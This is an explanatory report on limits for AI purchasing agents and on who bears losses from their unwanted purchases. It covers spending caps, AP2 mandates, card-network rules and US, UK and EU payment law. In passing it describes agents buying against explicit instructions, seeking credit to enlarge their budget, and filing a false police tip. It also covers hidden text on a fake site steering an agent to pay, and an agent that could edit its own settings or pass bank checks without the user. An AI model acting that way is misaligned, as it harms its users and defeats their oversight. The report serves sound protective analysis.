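A spending cap works best against purchases that exceed it. The happy-hour agent had about $1,001 in its account, so it could not have bought a Cybertruck. To block smaller unwanted purchases, the cap has to be close to what the task should cost. A $50 limit would have allowed Operator's order, as would almost any limit high enough to cover a week's groceries.

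Small charges call for a limit on total spending over time. None of De Kraker's checks would have exceeded a limit of $5 per payment, but a limit of $5 a day would have stopped the agent after six checks. The reminder to buy milk might then never have come, and a failure like that would matter much more if the agent were supposed to reorder medicine.

A spending cap does little to protect a shop when customers persuade its agent to give discounts, because the shop loses money by charging too little and discounts don't pass through its payment card. The agent needs a minimum price more than a spending cap, though a cap would still limit how much stock it could buy and then give away.

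The most serious gap in a spending limit is that an agent can still commit its owner to future payments. Luna's lease comes to $270,000 over three years, and the agent's whole budget of $100,000 would cover only 13 months of rent. Andon Labs signed the lease knowingly and can presumably pay. But an owner who gave an agent $100,000 and the power to sign leases could owe far more than that, and blocking the agent's card would stop the payments without ending the debt. An agent may also try to raise its own budget. According to bzh.life, Luna applied for credit, and a loan would have given it more money to spend but also a debt to repay.

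## Which limits keep an agent within its permission?

The only reported limit holding Luna to its $100,000 budget was an instruction. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of how such a limit can fail. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. The shop accepts the order because the user connected the agent to the account weeks earlier and the connection still permits checkout. Only the agent provider knew about the instruction not to buy.

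A limit can apply at several points between the user's instruction and the finished purchase or call. The times in the table are rough estimates.

| Where the limit acts | What it stops | What it cannot stop | The user's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | Many misunderstandings about the task | Actions the model takes by mistake or despite the instruction | A minute or two per task |
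| Narrow credentials | Actions outside the credential's scope | Bad choices inside the scope | Up to an hour at set-up |
| Controls at a bank or calling service | Payments over a cap, calls to blocked numbers | Poor purchases under the cap, harmful words on a permitted call | A few minutes at set-up, plus the odd wrongly refused action |
| Human approval | Actions the user recognises as wrong | Problems the request leaves out or the user overlooks | Seconds to minutes per action |
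| Records | Repeats of a mistake, if someone reads them | The first mistake | Regular reading |

### Instructions and credentials

An instruction to the agent can cover preferences that a bank can't check, such as an aisle seat. But the instruction fails when the model misjudges what it is doing, as Haiku did when it submitted a form by mistake.

For the shirt, the ideal credential would let the agent search but not check out. Many websites issue access tokens through OAuth, a standard that lets users give software access without sharing a password. Whether a token can block purchases depends on the scopes, or sets of permissions, that the shop offers. If one scope covers both searching and buying, the user can have the agent browse without logging in, or delete the saved card from the account. The user then has to complete any purchase personally.

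A narrow credential helps only if the agent can't reach a wider one, such as another logged-in account on its owner's computer. Giving the agent a separate computer with its own accounts avoids this problem but takes longer to set up.

Luitel proposes limits for each task. The agent provider would translate the user's request into rules that other companies' software can read, and the user would approve the rules. The shop would check them at checkout, so a ban on buying would stop the order even if the account allowed it. This works only if shops, payment companies and agent providers adopt a common format.

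### Limits on a phone line

It is safer to check outgoing numbers in the calling company's account than on the agent's own computer, because an agent with full access to that computer could change the settings.

The software can block calls to emergency numbers such as 911, 112 and 999, regardless of the model's output. This would not stop a call to a police station's ordinary number or a tip through a web form like Philadelphia's. The block would also stop the rare call from an agent whose owner really has collapsed. An owner who worries about that can let the agent phone a relative, who can decide whether to call an ambulance.

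A rate limit reduces the damage when an agent repeats a mistake. With a limit of 20 calls a day, an agent would need 500 days to make the 10,000 unlawful calls in the earlier example. At $500 per ordinary violation, a day's calls would cost at most $10,000. The first wrong call still goes through, and a business with many legitimate customers would need a higher limit.

A list of allowed numbers is stricter. ClawdTalk's line, which can reach only the agent's owner, is the extreme case. But an agent restricted to a list can't phone a plumber it has just found unless his number is already there. The owner could approve the number for a day, which takes a few seconds. None of these controls limits what the agent says on the call, so it could still agree to a $600 deposit.

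### How AP2 secures a purchase

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards. AP2 adds signed records, called mandates, to a purchase. The digital signatures let other companies check who signed a record and whether anyone has changed it.

Version 0.2, which AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out, has two mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers the amount, the payee and the card, and goes to the companies that handle the payment. AP2's *Flow Examples* describe a purchase with the user present:

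1. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs a checkout record with the details of the order.
2. The agent asks the credential provider, a company that supplies the user's payment details, which cards it can use, and picks one.
3. The agent drafts both mandates. A "trusted surface", which is a screen run by ordinary software with no language model, shows them to the user. The user approves with a fingerprint, for example, and the trusted surface signs both mandates.
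4. The credential provider checks the payment mandate, sometimes together with the card network, and issues a payment token for that purchase.
5. The agent gives the merchant the token and the checkout mandate. The merchant compares the mandate with the cart and starts the payment.
6. The merchant's payment processor checks that the payment mandate matches the checkout. The processor and the merchant then each sign a receipt.

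Both mandates contain a hash, a short code that software calculates from the merchant's signed checkout. If anyone later changes the price or the shoe size, the hash no longer matches and the checks fail.

The payment companies see the merchant, the amount, the card and the hash, but don't need to see the items. This protects the user's privacy, but it also means a bank can't tell a refundable ticket from a non-refundable one.

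AP2 lets a trusted agent provider sign with its own key, instead of the user's, after it has obtained the user's approval. The provider's signature shows only that the provider recorded an approval, so its value as evidence depends on the provider's software and honesty.

### When the user is absent

A user may want an agent to buy a pair of shoes once the price falls below $100, perhaps overnight. The user has no cart to approve yet, so they approve conditions instead. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the agent must first tell the user how it has interpreted the request. The trusted surface then signs "open" mandates that contain the conditions and a key identifying the agent, so that no other agent can use them. The mandates should expire as soon as the task allows. A sample mandate in the documentation lasts an hour, though waiting for a lower price could take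 weeks.

When the agent finds the shoes, the merchant signs the checkout as before. The agent then signs "closed" mandates for this purchase with its own key and sends them with the open ones. The merchant checks the items against the user's conditions, and the credential provider checks the payment. They must run these checks in ordinary code, even if they use language models elsewhere. If either can't determine whether a condition is met, it can return an error that brings the user back to approve the final purchase.

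AP2 offers weaker protection against buying the same thing twice. Two carts could each satisfy the same open mandate, so the agent's software has to wait for one cart to be rejected before it tries another. Payment companies may refuse overlapping mandates, but the protocol doesn't require them to.

AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, also find gaps in how current protocols authorise payments, because signed mandates prove what the agent bought but do not protect the choice it made before signing.

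### What Visa and Mastercard require

*Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates Visa's framework for agent payments to 18 April 2026. According to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, Visa's main requirements are that a company offering such payments register with the network, verify the user's instruction, enforce transaction controls that match what the user delegated, and keep records of each transaction.

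A provider must register with Visa so that Visa can check its agents' signatures before releasing card credentials. PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers* describes a user who sets a $500 limit for a hotel. Visa stores the instruction, compares the agent's purchase with it and forwards the payment to the card issuer if they match.

According to its *Agentic Commerce Framework*, Mastercard also registers and verifies each agent, which then pays with a traceable token. Zacks' *Can the Launch of AP4M Strengthen MA's Position in AI-Powered Commerce* reports that a separate service for payments between machines enforces spending controls and authorisation rules.

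The card schemes mainly control which agents can get a payment token, while AP2 gives all parties a common format for recording what the user approved. The two approaches increasingly overlap. Axios' *Mastercard moves to set the rules for AI commerce* (2026) reports that Mastercard is working on agent standards with Google and Microsoft. According to AlgeriaTech, Mastercard and Google released Verifiable Intent in March 2026, an open-source format that links a user's identity and instructions to the outcome of a purchase.

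Registration also helps legitimate agents shop online. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* points out that merchants' anti-bot tools may otherwise block them. But a registered agent can still choose the wrong product, and the controls don't restrict an agent that types its owner's card number into a checkout page.

Purchases an agent makes while the user is absent don't fit the payment networks' existing categories. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* explains that a payment started by a merchant must refer to an earlier one started by the customer, but an agent may choose a merchant the customer has never used. A payment started by the customer normally requires the customer to take part. By April 2026, Visa's public rules expressly addressed agent payments, but no network had a separate category for those made in the user's absence.

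### A trip for under $3,000

PYMNTS gives the example of a shopper who tells an agent to book a vacation for under $3,000. The shopper approved a budget, but the agent still chooses the airline and decides whether to accept a non-refundable fare and whether to add insurance. Suppose it books flights for $1,840, a hotel for $1,049 and insurance for $110.99. The total is $2,999.99, which is within the budget.

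The outward journey has a one-hour connection, a problem Goodwin also uses as an example. In that hour the traveller has to clear customs, collect a suitcase and check it in again, so the non-refundable ticket is practically unusable.

A cap at the bank would have allowed all three payments. If it applied to each payment separately, it would also have allowed three payments of $2,900, or $8,700 in total. AP2 has a budget condition that adds up repeated payments under one mandate, which would prevent the larger loss but not the bad ticket.

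AP2's other conditions don't help much with a trip either. The user can limit the items only by listing acceptable products, which is easy for two colours of a shoe but impractical for every acceptable journey. The date condition covers when the agent pays, not when the user travels. Davis Wright Tremaine listed refundability among the parameters of AP2's first version, but the conditions defined in version 0.2 do not include it. Developers can add a refundability condition if they specify the data it needs and how software should check it.

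| Extra condition | What it would prevent | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Refundable fare | Losing the $1,840 | The hotel may keep its $1,049 |
| At least three hours for a connection with customs | The missed flight | The second flight may leave from another airport |
| Total includes bags and local fees | Extra charges that break the budget | A 3 a.m. arrival may require an expensive taxi |
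| Arrival by Friday evening | Missing a Saturday wedding | The traveller may need a visa for the stopover |

Each condition fixes one problem, and a careful traveller could keep adding more conditions. Goodwin argues that nobody can specify every contingency, so users can always object to a detail they never approved. A user might say that the request obviously required a usable ticket. Most people would agree, but a payment company can't test whether a ticket is usable the way it tests whether $2,999.99 is less than $3,000. The agent may also lack facts the user never thought to mention, such as a bad knee or a passport that expires in May.

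Conditions can also conflict. If a refundable fare costs $400 more and puts the trip over budget, the agent has to drop a condition or stop. The user should decide in advance which to do, so that the choice isn't left to the agent.

When an agent books a trip, setting a few firm conditions and having the user check the final itinerary probably works better than a long list of conditions. The check takes a few minutes and should happen before the agent pays for anything it can't cancel. Goodwin accepts that making users review the terms before every purchase would reduce risk but make the product less attractive. That drawback matters more for weekly groceries than for a $3,000 holiday.

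### Approvals that people still read

Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) argues that requiring human approval removes much of an agent's efficiency and may not protect users anyway, since people often accept complex terms without reading them carefully. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved 93% of permission requests. This partly supports the argument, but it doesn't prove that users stopped reading the requests, since most of them may have been reasonable.

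Anthropic found that new users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some had probably switched from approving each step to watching the work as a whole. That kind of oversight isn't possible when an agent shops while its user is asleep.

The number of approval requests matters. If an agent asks 40 times a day and each answer takes 15 seconds, the user spends ten minutes a day on approvals. If one request in 200 is harmful, it arrives about once every five days, among 199 that should be approved, and few people would still be reading closely by then.

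Goodwin recommends keeping approvals for riskier payments, such as those with unusual merchants, unusual amounts or new payment methods. The software should decide when to ask, since a model that misjudges a purchase may also misjudge whether it needs approval. The request must also go to the owner, which Ash's did not. If the owner doesn't answer, the payment should not go through, even if the owner misses an overnight discount.

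A second model can take over some approvals, but the supervising agent in Anthropic's office shop granted far more requests for leniency than it refused.

### Records

Anthropic's logs contained the false Philadelphia tip for 72 days before the company found it. A log limits an agent only if someone reads it in time to act. For most people, an alert for every payment works better than a log, because it can arrive while the merchant still accepts cancellations.

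The owner should keep a copy where the agent can't edit it. Banks and calling companies already hold separate records, but Luitel notes that each company can verify only its own part of a transaction. In the shirt example, the shop's order, the payment and the instruction not to buy may all be recorded accurately, but in different places with nothing to connect them. Luitel suggests giving each task a temporary reference number that every company stores. Such records can later help people decide who bears a loss. The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents authorised to act for users to keep real-time records of their actions.

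Another project, the Legal Context Protocol, records the merchant's terms. The American Arbitration Association, which helps run the project, says in *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* that the protocol neither slows nor blocks a transaction. PYMNTS reports that it halts expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them, but the association's account is more reliable. An agent could therefore use the protocol to read the terms before buying the $1,840 fare, and the record could later prove that the fare was non-refundable, but the protocol would not stop the purchase.

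### Singapore's guidance for organisations

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. It is voluntary, four-part guidance for organisations that deploy agents.

Before using an agent, organisations should assess the risks, choose suitable tasks, and limit the agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data. A travel company might let an agent search for and hold bookings but not pay for them. People must also remain meaningfully accountable, so the organisation should assign responsibilities and decide which important actions need human approval. The authority warns about automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has worked well before.

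The third part covers technical controls throughout the agent's life, including tests before release, access only to approved services, and monitoring after release. Under the last part, organisations should tell users what the agent can do and train them to use it responsibly.

The framework combines most of the limits above, and each organisation decides how strict to make them. It suits a company with staff who can test an agent and watch its logs, whereas someone who runs OpenClaw at home has to do both alone.

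## Who pays when an agent makes a purchase the user did not want?

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a refundable flight for less than $400, and the agent buys a non-refundable one for $900. The airline is genuine, and the agent paid with details the user had given it. An article on Mondaq, a website that publishes law firms' writing, calls such purchases "misauthorized". The user delegated the task and the merchant had no reason to doubt the order, but the agent did not buy what the user asked for. Lawmakers wrote payment rules mainly for simpler cases, such as theft.

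The user may avoid the loss by acting quickly. If a flight is at least a week away, a US Department of Transportation rule requires the airline either to let customers cancel without penalty within 24 hours of booking or to hold a fare for 24 hours without payment. The rule doesn't apply to online travel agencies. If the user notices after three days and the airline refuses a refund, the chance of recovering the money depends largely on how the agent paid.

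### Debit card or bank account

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its detailed rules, Regulation E, cover most electronic payments from a consumer's bank account, including debit card payments. They limit the consumer's loss only if a payment was unauthorised. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines an unauthorised transfer as one "initiated by a person other than the consumer without actual authority" and from which the consumer receives no benefit.

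The definition excludes transfers by a person who "was furnished the access device" by the consumer, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised. An access device can be a card, a code or any other means of reaching the account. If a relative or co-worker, for example, exceeds the authority the consumer gave them, the official commentary makes the consumer "fully liable" for what that person spends.

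If an agent is like the relative, the $900 payment counts as authorised and the user bears the loss. The user could object that the regulation defines a "person" as a human or an organisation and that software is neither, but this probably doesn't help. If the agent is only a tool, the user initiated the payment. If the agent provider initiated it, the provider is an organisation to which the user furnished the card. If no person initiated it, the payment falls outside the definition of an unauthorised transfer. That definition also excludes payments that benefit the user, as a ticket to the right city on the right day arguably does.

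Goodwin considers the question of whether the customer or the bank pays "largely settled" in the bank's favour. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that other financial services attorneys think agents could test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation. No published court decision appears to have applied the furnished-access rule to an AI agent, so both views rest on the rule's wording and on cases about people.

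The bank must still investigate a complaint. According to the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, it must start promptly and cannot require the customer to contact the merchant first. But once the bank learns that the user gave the agent the card, it has a good reason to refuse a refund.

### Credit card

For credit cards, the Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z limit a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* defines unauthorised use as use by someone without "actual, implied, or apparent authority" that gives the cardholder no benefit. Under the commentary, a cardholder who gives someone a card is liable when that person exceeds their authority, until the cardholder notifies the issuer. For an agent with the user's card, the result is the same as under Regulation E, although the credit card definition looks less generous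 because Regulation E mentions only actual authority.

Apparent authority depends on what an outsider could infer. It is hard to apply to the flight because the airline saw only a card number on a web page and probably assumed the visitor was the cardholder. State law decides whether authority existed, so courts in different states could disagree. The commentary on exceeded authority would still favour the card issuer.

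The closest precedents involve dishonest employees. In *DBI Architects, P.C. v. American Express Travel-Related Services Co., Inc* (2004, reproduced on FindLaw), an accounting manager had herself added to her company's card account without the company's knowledge and charged $133,254.79 in personal purchases. American Express sent ten monthly statements listing her charges, and she paid them with company cheques. The federal appeals court in Washington held that the company had given her apparent authority by repeatedly paying the statements, not by failing to read them. A New York appeals court had earlier ruled in *Minskoff* that failing to examine the statements was enough.

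These cases matter if an agent uses a card that the user never gave it, such as one saved in the browser. The first purchase might well be unauthorised, but a user who keeps paying statements that list the agent's purchases could lose the right to contest later ones. The Washington court suggested that automatic payments, made before the cardholder has seen the charges, might be different.

Credit cards offer a second way to recover money. If a merchant doesn't resolve a dispute over a purchase, the cardholder can raise most claims against the card issuer, up to the amount still unpaid. The purchase must usually exceed $50 and take place in the cardholder's state or within 100 miles of home, and the cardholder must first try to settle with the merchant. State law determines where an online purchase takes place. Goodwin adds that cardholders can dispute charges for goods or services that they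 did not accept or that the merchant did not deliver as agreed.

Neither right applies well to the flight purchase, because the airline supplied the ticket it described. The user will probably have to pay, unless the airline or the issuer agrees to a refund.

### Wire or business payment

Suppose the user is a small company whose agent pays a travel agency by wire. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which all states have adopted in nearly identical form, governs the payment. Under New York's version (New York State Senate, *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders*, 2025), a payment order can be "effective as the order of the customer, whether or not authorized" if the bank and customer agreed on a security procedure, the procedure was commercially reasonable, and the bank proves that it followed the procedure in good faith.

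The company therefore bears the loss on a $900 fare if the agent logged in with the company's credentials and passed the agreed checks. The bank doesn't need to show that anyone approved the purchase.

Article 4A also lets the company protect itself in advance. Its bank must follow the company's recorded instructions about which orders to accept, as long as they don't conflict with the company's agreement with the bank and arrive in time for the bank to act. If the company had told its bank to refuse any order above $400, it could argue that the $900 payment did not bind it. An instruction to pay only for refundable fares would be much harder to enforce.

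Courts have traditionally applied Article 4A to consumers' wires too. In January 2025, a federal judge in New York broke with this approach in the state attorney general's case against Citibank. Mondaq's *Does Regulation E Apply To Consumer Online Wire Transfers?* explains that the judge divided a wire into parts and held that the Electronic Fund Transfer Act covers the consumer's online order and the resulting debit, but not the transfer between banks.

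Citibank argues on appeal that a wire is a single transfer. It also argues that Congress would not have needed to extend some of the Act's protections to money sent abroad, as it did in 2010, if the Act already covered consumers' wires. The appeal was still pending on 4 May 2026, according to Cozen O'Connor's *Second Circuit Decision Pending on Whether Reg E Applies* (2026). A victory for the state would help customers whose logins are stolen, but it would do little for the user in the flight case, because Regulation E's rule on furnished access would then apply.

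### Crypto wallet

Regulation E covers only accounts "held directly or indirectly by a financial institution". A wallet whose private key is on the user's own computer is not such an account, so no bank has a duty to investigate. As with any confirmed crypto transfer, the user gets the $900 back only if the seller chooses to return it.

The law is less clear when an exchange holds the wallet for its customer. In *Rider v. Uphold* (2023), a federal judge in New York accepted that cryptocurrency can count as "funds" under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. But a customer who gave an agent access would still face the same exclusion as the debit card user.

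### A claim against the agent provider

The user may have a claim against the agent provider, however the agent paid. Goodwin sees this as the main legal risk in agent payments because no US payment statute resolves it. Courts would apply ordinary contract and agency law, considering what the user asked for, how the agent interpreted the request, and what records exist.

The user has a fairly strong case over the flight, because they clearly set a $400 limit and required a refundable ticket, and the agent broke both conditions. A signed mandate would make those conditions easier to prove. If the user still takes the flight, the loss is at least the $500 above the limit. If the trip falls through, the loss is the whole $900, since the user would have got the money back on a refundable ticket.

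Many providers disclaim responsibility for purchases from other merchants. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* notes that courts might find a disclaimer that shifts all responsibility to the user unconscionable (grossly unfair) and refuse to enforce it. But few people would sue over $500, and someone who runs OpenClaw at home may have no provider to sue.

### Theft, manipulation and revoked permission

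The table shows who would probably bear the loss if the facts were different.

| What happened | Debit card or bank account | Credit card | Business wire | Self-held crypto wallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief uses stolen details to buy the ticket | Mostly the bank, if the user reports it promptly | The issuer or merchant | The bank or the company, depending on where the thief got the details | The user |
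| A fake airline site tricks the agent into paying | Unsettled | Probably the issuer or merchant | Probably the company | The user |
| The user told the bank to refuse the agent's payments before it bought | The bank | The issuer or merchant | The bank, if it had time to act | The user, since there is no bank to notify |

How much a user loses to a stolen debit card depends on how quickly they report the theft. eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* limits the loss to $50 if the user reports the theft within two business days of learning of it, and to $500 after that. Someone who ignores a bank statement for more than 60 days can lose more. Carelessness, such as keeping a PIN with the card, does not increase these amounts. A credit card user owes nothing, not even the usual $50, when a thief orders online using only the details printed on the card.

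The CFPB also treats a payment as unauthorised if a consumer shared account details with another company and a hacker stole them from that company. An agent provider would seem to count as such a company, so giving an agent a bank login doesn't make the user responsible for payments by a hacker who steals it from the provider.

Businesses have less protection against theft. Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 4-A-203* contains an exception to the rule on verified orders, but the exception does not apply if the thief got the necessary information from a source the customer controlled, even if the customer was not at fault. The company would probably bear the loss if a thief copied the login from the computer running its agent. It is harder to say who would bear the loss if the thief copied it from the agent provider's server.

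When someone manipulates an agent, it can be unclear who initiated the payment. If hidden text on a fake airline site makes the agent reveal the card number and a fraudster then uses it, that payment is probably unauthorised. If the text instead persuades the agent to send the money itself, a bank could argue that the user gave the agent access and must bear the loss. The credit card commentary is more helpful to the user, because it covers a fraudster who never obtained the card but "otherwise initiated the transaction" through fraud.

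To withdraw permission, the user has to tell the bank or card issuer. Suppose the user switches off purchases in the agent's settings on Monday, the agent buys the $900 ticket anyway on Tuesday, and the user phones the bank on Wednesday. The user still has to pay for the ticket. If the user had phoned on Monday, the payment would be unauthorised, unless the user took the flight and so benefited from it. Asking for a new card number as well is safer, because the bank may be unable to tell the agent from the user.

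### Why a blameless merchant can lose

In a chargeback, the card issuer credits the customer and recovers the money through the card network from the merchant's bank, which takes it from the merchant. The merchant can respond with evidence, and if the banks still disagree, the network decides. The network's rules govern this process and can give the customer more protection than the law requires.

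When someone orders online with a stolen card number, card networks usually make the merchant bear the loss unless the card issuer verified the buyer with an extra check. An honest merchant can therefore lose both the goods and the payment.

Disputes over an agent's purchases are harder to resolve because some of the evidence may be missing. The airline can show that its checkout page described the fare as non-refundable, but the user's instruction is in the records of the agent provider, which may not be part of the dispute. If the user says they never made the purchase, the claim may look like ordinary fraud to the card issuer. If the chargeback succeeds after the plane has left, the airline loses the fare and can no longer resell the seat.

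Goodwin also expects some customers who merely regret a purchase to claim a failure to deliver what was agreed. Merchants with many chargebacks risk penalties and can lose the ability to take card payments. Large merchants can negotiate contracts that pass such losses to the company running the agent, but small ones seldom have the bargaining power. Some companies prefer to keep agents out. United Airlines has blocked unauthorised agents from booking flights, according to Blaze Media (2026).

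### What companies' terms add

Several companies rewrote their terms in 2026 to deal with agents.

| Company | Who is responsible | Conditions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Target, from 22 March 2026 | The customer, for purchases by a Gemini agent the customer has authorised | The customer must review the agent's activity; the normal returns policy applies |
| Wells Fargo, from 24 November 2026 | The customer, even if the agent exceeds its instructions | The customer must keep proof of having revoked the agent's permission and remains responsible until the bank has notice |
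| Citi, updated in November 2026 | The customer who gave a third-party agent access | Applies even if someone hacks the agent, but not to Citi's own AI tools |
| JPMorgan Chase, from 1 January 2027 | The customer, for everything the agent does | Chase also prohibits outside agents from logging in with a customer's details |

According to Thubron's *Target puts customers on the hook for AI shopping assistant errors*, an agent's purchases are "considered transactions authorized by you" under Target's terms, which do not guarantee that the agent will act as the customer intends. In practice, the returns policy may matter more than these terms. A customer whose agent buys a $900 television instead of a $400 one can return it, but the airline in the example refuses to refund the ticket.

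Wells Fargo's terms are more detailed. *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes them as saying that an agent's instructions are "deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you". The bank accepts no duty to check the agent's authority or monitor its transactions. Realtid's *Bankerna* describes a requirement that customers keep proof of revocation. American Banker first reported this requirement and said it appeared to be new among banks. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if a customer can prove that they told the agent to stop but it carries on anyway. The terms appear to leave the customer responsible until the bank has been told.

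TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* quotes a Citi spokesperson, who explained the bank's change by saying that customers who grant agents access "are responsible for activities conducted through those agents". The article also reports that PNC and Citizens have made similar changes.

These terms change little for the $900 flight, since Regulation E already leaves a debit card user with the loss. They matter more where they demand more of the customer than the law does. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act invalidates any agreement that waives a consumer's rights under it, whether the other party is a bank or a shop. A term that makes customers pay after a hacker takes over an agent appears to conflict with the CFPB's guidance on stolen account details. A demand for proof of revocation could also be challenged, because Regulation E requires only that the customer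 notify the bank. However, the guidance does not bind courts, and no court appears to have ruled on these terms yet.

Banks have a commercial motive to discourage outside agents, as well as real security concerns. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* reports that banks fear agents will move household savings from accounts paying about 0.1% to alternatives paying 3.3% to 5%. On $10,000, the customer would earn $330 to $500 a year instead of $10. By one estimate, these transfers could cost banks $47 billion a year.

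American Express is the only credit card company that protects customers against incorrect purchases by AI agents, according to Kiplinger. Kiplinger doesn't give the conditions, so it's unclear whether the protection would cover the flight. The company might cover only agents connected through an approved channel, or might not count the wrong type of fare as an error. The investor David Sacks says in Blaze Media that American Express is an authorised connection in Muse, Meta's AI assistant, and that users can grant, limit and withdraw its access there.

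People who use crypto tools tend to bear the risk themselves. Coinbase publishes AgentKit, a toolkit for connecting agents to wallets, under the open-source Apache 2.0 licence. Under that licence, the software comes "as is", and most liability for damages is excluded unless the law or a written agreement provides otherwise. A developer who used it to build a flight-booking agent would therefore be unlikely to recover the $900 from Coinbase.

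### The United Kingdom and the European Union

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive and the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank. If they did not, the bank must normally refund them by the end of the next business day. Payers can be liable for up to €50 in the EU or £35 in the UK when someone uses their lost or stolen payment details, and for the whole loss if they were grossly negligent. Under Regulation E in the US, gross negligence does not make consumers liable for the whole loss.

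European and British banks must also verify most online payments with two separate factors, such as a phone and a fingerprint, and link the approval to an exact amount and payee, so the flight's price would usually appear on the user's phone before the money moved. A user who approved it would have trouble arguing that they had not consented. An agent that can read the bank's text messages might pass the check without the user, and the bank could then accuse the user of failing to protect their login.

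One refund rule could help the user even if the payment was authorised. It covers payments initiated by or through the merchant, including card payments. The payer can reclaim the money within eight weeks if the authorisation did not specify the exact amount and the charge was higher than they could reasonably have expected. Someone who authorised "less than $400" and was charged $900 seems to meet both conditions. The bank could argue that the agent accepted an exact price at checkout on the user's behalf. The result depends on whether the user's instruction or the agent's click counts as the authorisation.

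Shoppers in the UK and EU can also usually cancel online orders for goods within 14 days, but this right doesn't cover flights. British credit card holders can claim against the issuer if a merchant breaks its contract over an item costing between £100 and £30,000. That doesn't help here either, because the airline has not broken its contract. The protection matters more if the airline collapses. The barrister Dunham warns in *When AI spends our money, who pays* that an agent might book a £2,000 holiday using a payment method without this protection.

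British banks must also refund up to £85,000 to most people who send a bank transfer because a fraudster tricked them. Regulators designed this scheme for deceived humans, and how it would apply if the fraudster deceived only the agent is unclear.

Reform is under way, but no regulator has yet decided who should pay for an agent's mistake. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority says existing consumer law applies whether a person or an AI system makes a decision, according to TechRound. In January 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority began a review of AI's long-term effects on retail financial services. The Treasury is working on agent payments and on changes to the two-factor rules. EU negotiators provisionally agreed in November 2025 on a regulation to replace much of the current payments directive.

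British merchants disagree about who should pay. When the Payments Association asked them who should be liable for a disputed £2,000 purchase by an AI agent, 24% said it would depend on the circumstances, 21% favoured sharing liability, and 18% chose the AI vendor. In the same research, 58% believed agents had already bought something through their systems.

### Did the user accept the risk?

Banks argue that a customer who authorised an agent should pay for its misunderstandings. KSL reports that Bank of America, Capital One and ING are among those warning that customers may have to pay for such charges. The argument has some force because the user chose the agent, gave it the card and could have set a lower limit, while the bank saw a valid payment and no instruction about refundable fares. If banks had to refund every disappointing purchase, careful customers would help pay for careless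 ones, and some people would keep the goods and blame the agent.

An agent with a user's card is only partly comparable to a relative who borrows it, because most people know whether their brother is reliable but can't judge an agent from a few good results. Kacy Kim, a marketing professor at Bryant University, makes the related point in Realtid that consumers approve an agent's goals but not every click it makes.

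Users can learn little from experience. Suppose an agent makes one bad purchase in 1,000, with an average loss of $500, and each user makes 50 purchases a year. A user would then see a bad purchase about once every 20 years on average.

Expected loss per user: 50 × 0.001 × $500 = $25 a year

Time between bad purchases for one user: 1,000 / 50 = 20 years

Bad purchases among one million users: 1,000,000 × 50 × 0.001 = 50,000 a year

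Most users would see no problem for years and might reasonably conclude that the agent was safe. If customers reported failures, the provider would see 50,000 a year and could look for their causes. It could also cover the losses by charging each user about $25 a year, plus the cost of handling claims. The Washington court in *DBI* cited similar reasoning for making card issuers bear most fraud losses: liability encourages efficient precautions.

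This reply supports a claim against the agent provider much better than one against the bank. The bank usually can't see the instruction or repair the agent. The provider can do both, and it could limit false claims by promising refunds only when the agent breaks a recorded condition. The $400 ceiling and the refundable fare are easy to check. If the user simply dislikes the itinerary, that is harder to check, and it is fairer for the user to bear the loss.

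Until providers make such promises, users can limit their losses themselves. Kiplinger recommends giving an agent a separate bank account with a small balance. With $450 in that account and no overdraft, the payment for the $900 flight would have failed.

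## When is a person or company bound by what an agent says or agrees?

A nearly empty account limits what an agent can pay now, but not what it can promise to pay later. Suppose the agent that phoned the plumber about a repair also orders a new boiler for $4,000, payable on delivery. No money has moved, so the payment rules don't help. If the user refuses the boiler, the plumber, who has only spoken to software, has to show that the user agreed to buy it.

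### Contracts that no human reviewed

The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for US states, completed the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA) in 1999. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The act defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start or answer transactions without a person reviewing each one. Future of Privacy Forum notes that this definition covers automated purchasing in supply chains and could cover AI shopping agents.

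Section 14 contains three rules. The first, which appears in *Automated transaction* in the West Virginia Code, allows two electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or agreed. The second allows an electronic agent to form a contract with a human. The third, which Colorado's *Automated transaction* statute also includes, leaves the contract's terms to ordinary law.

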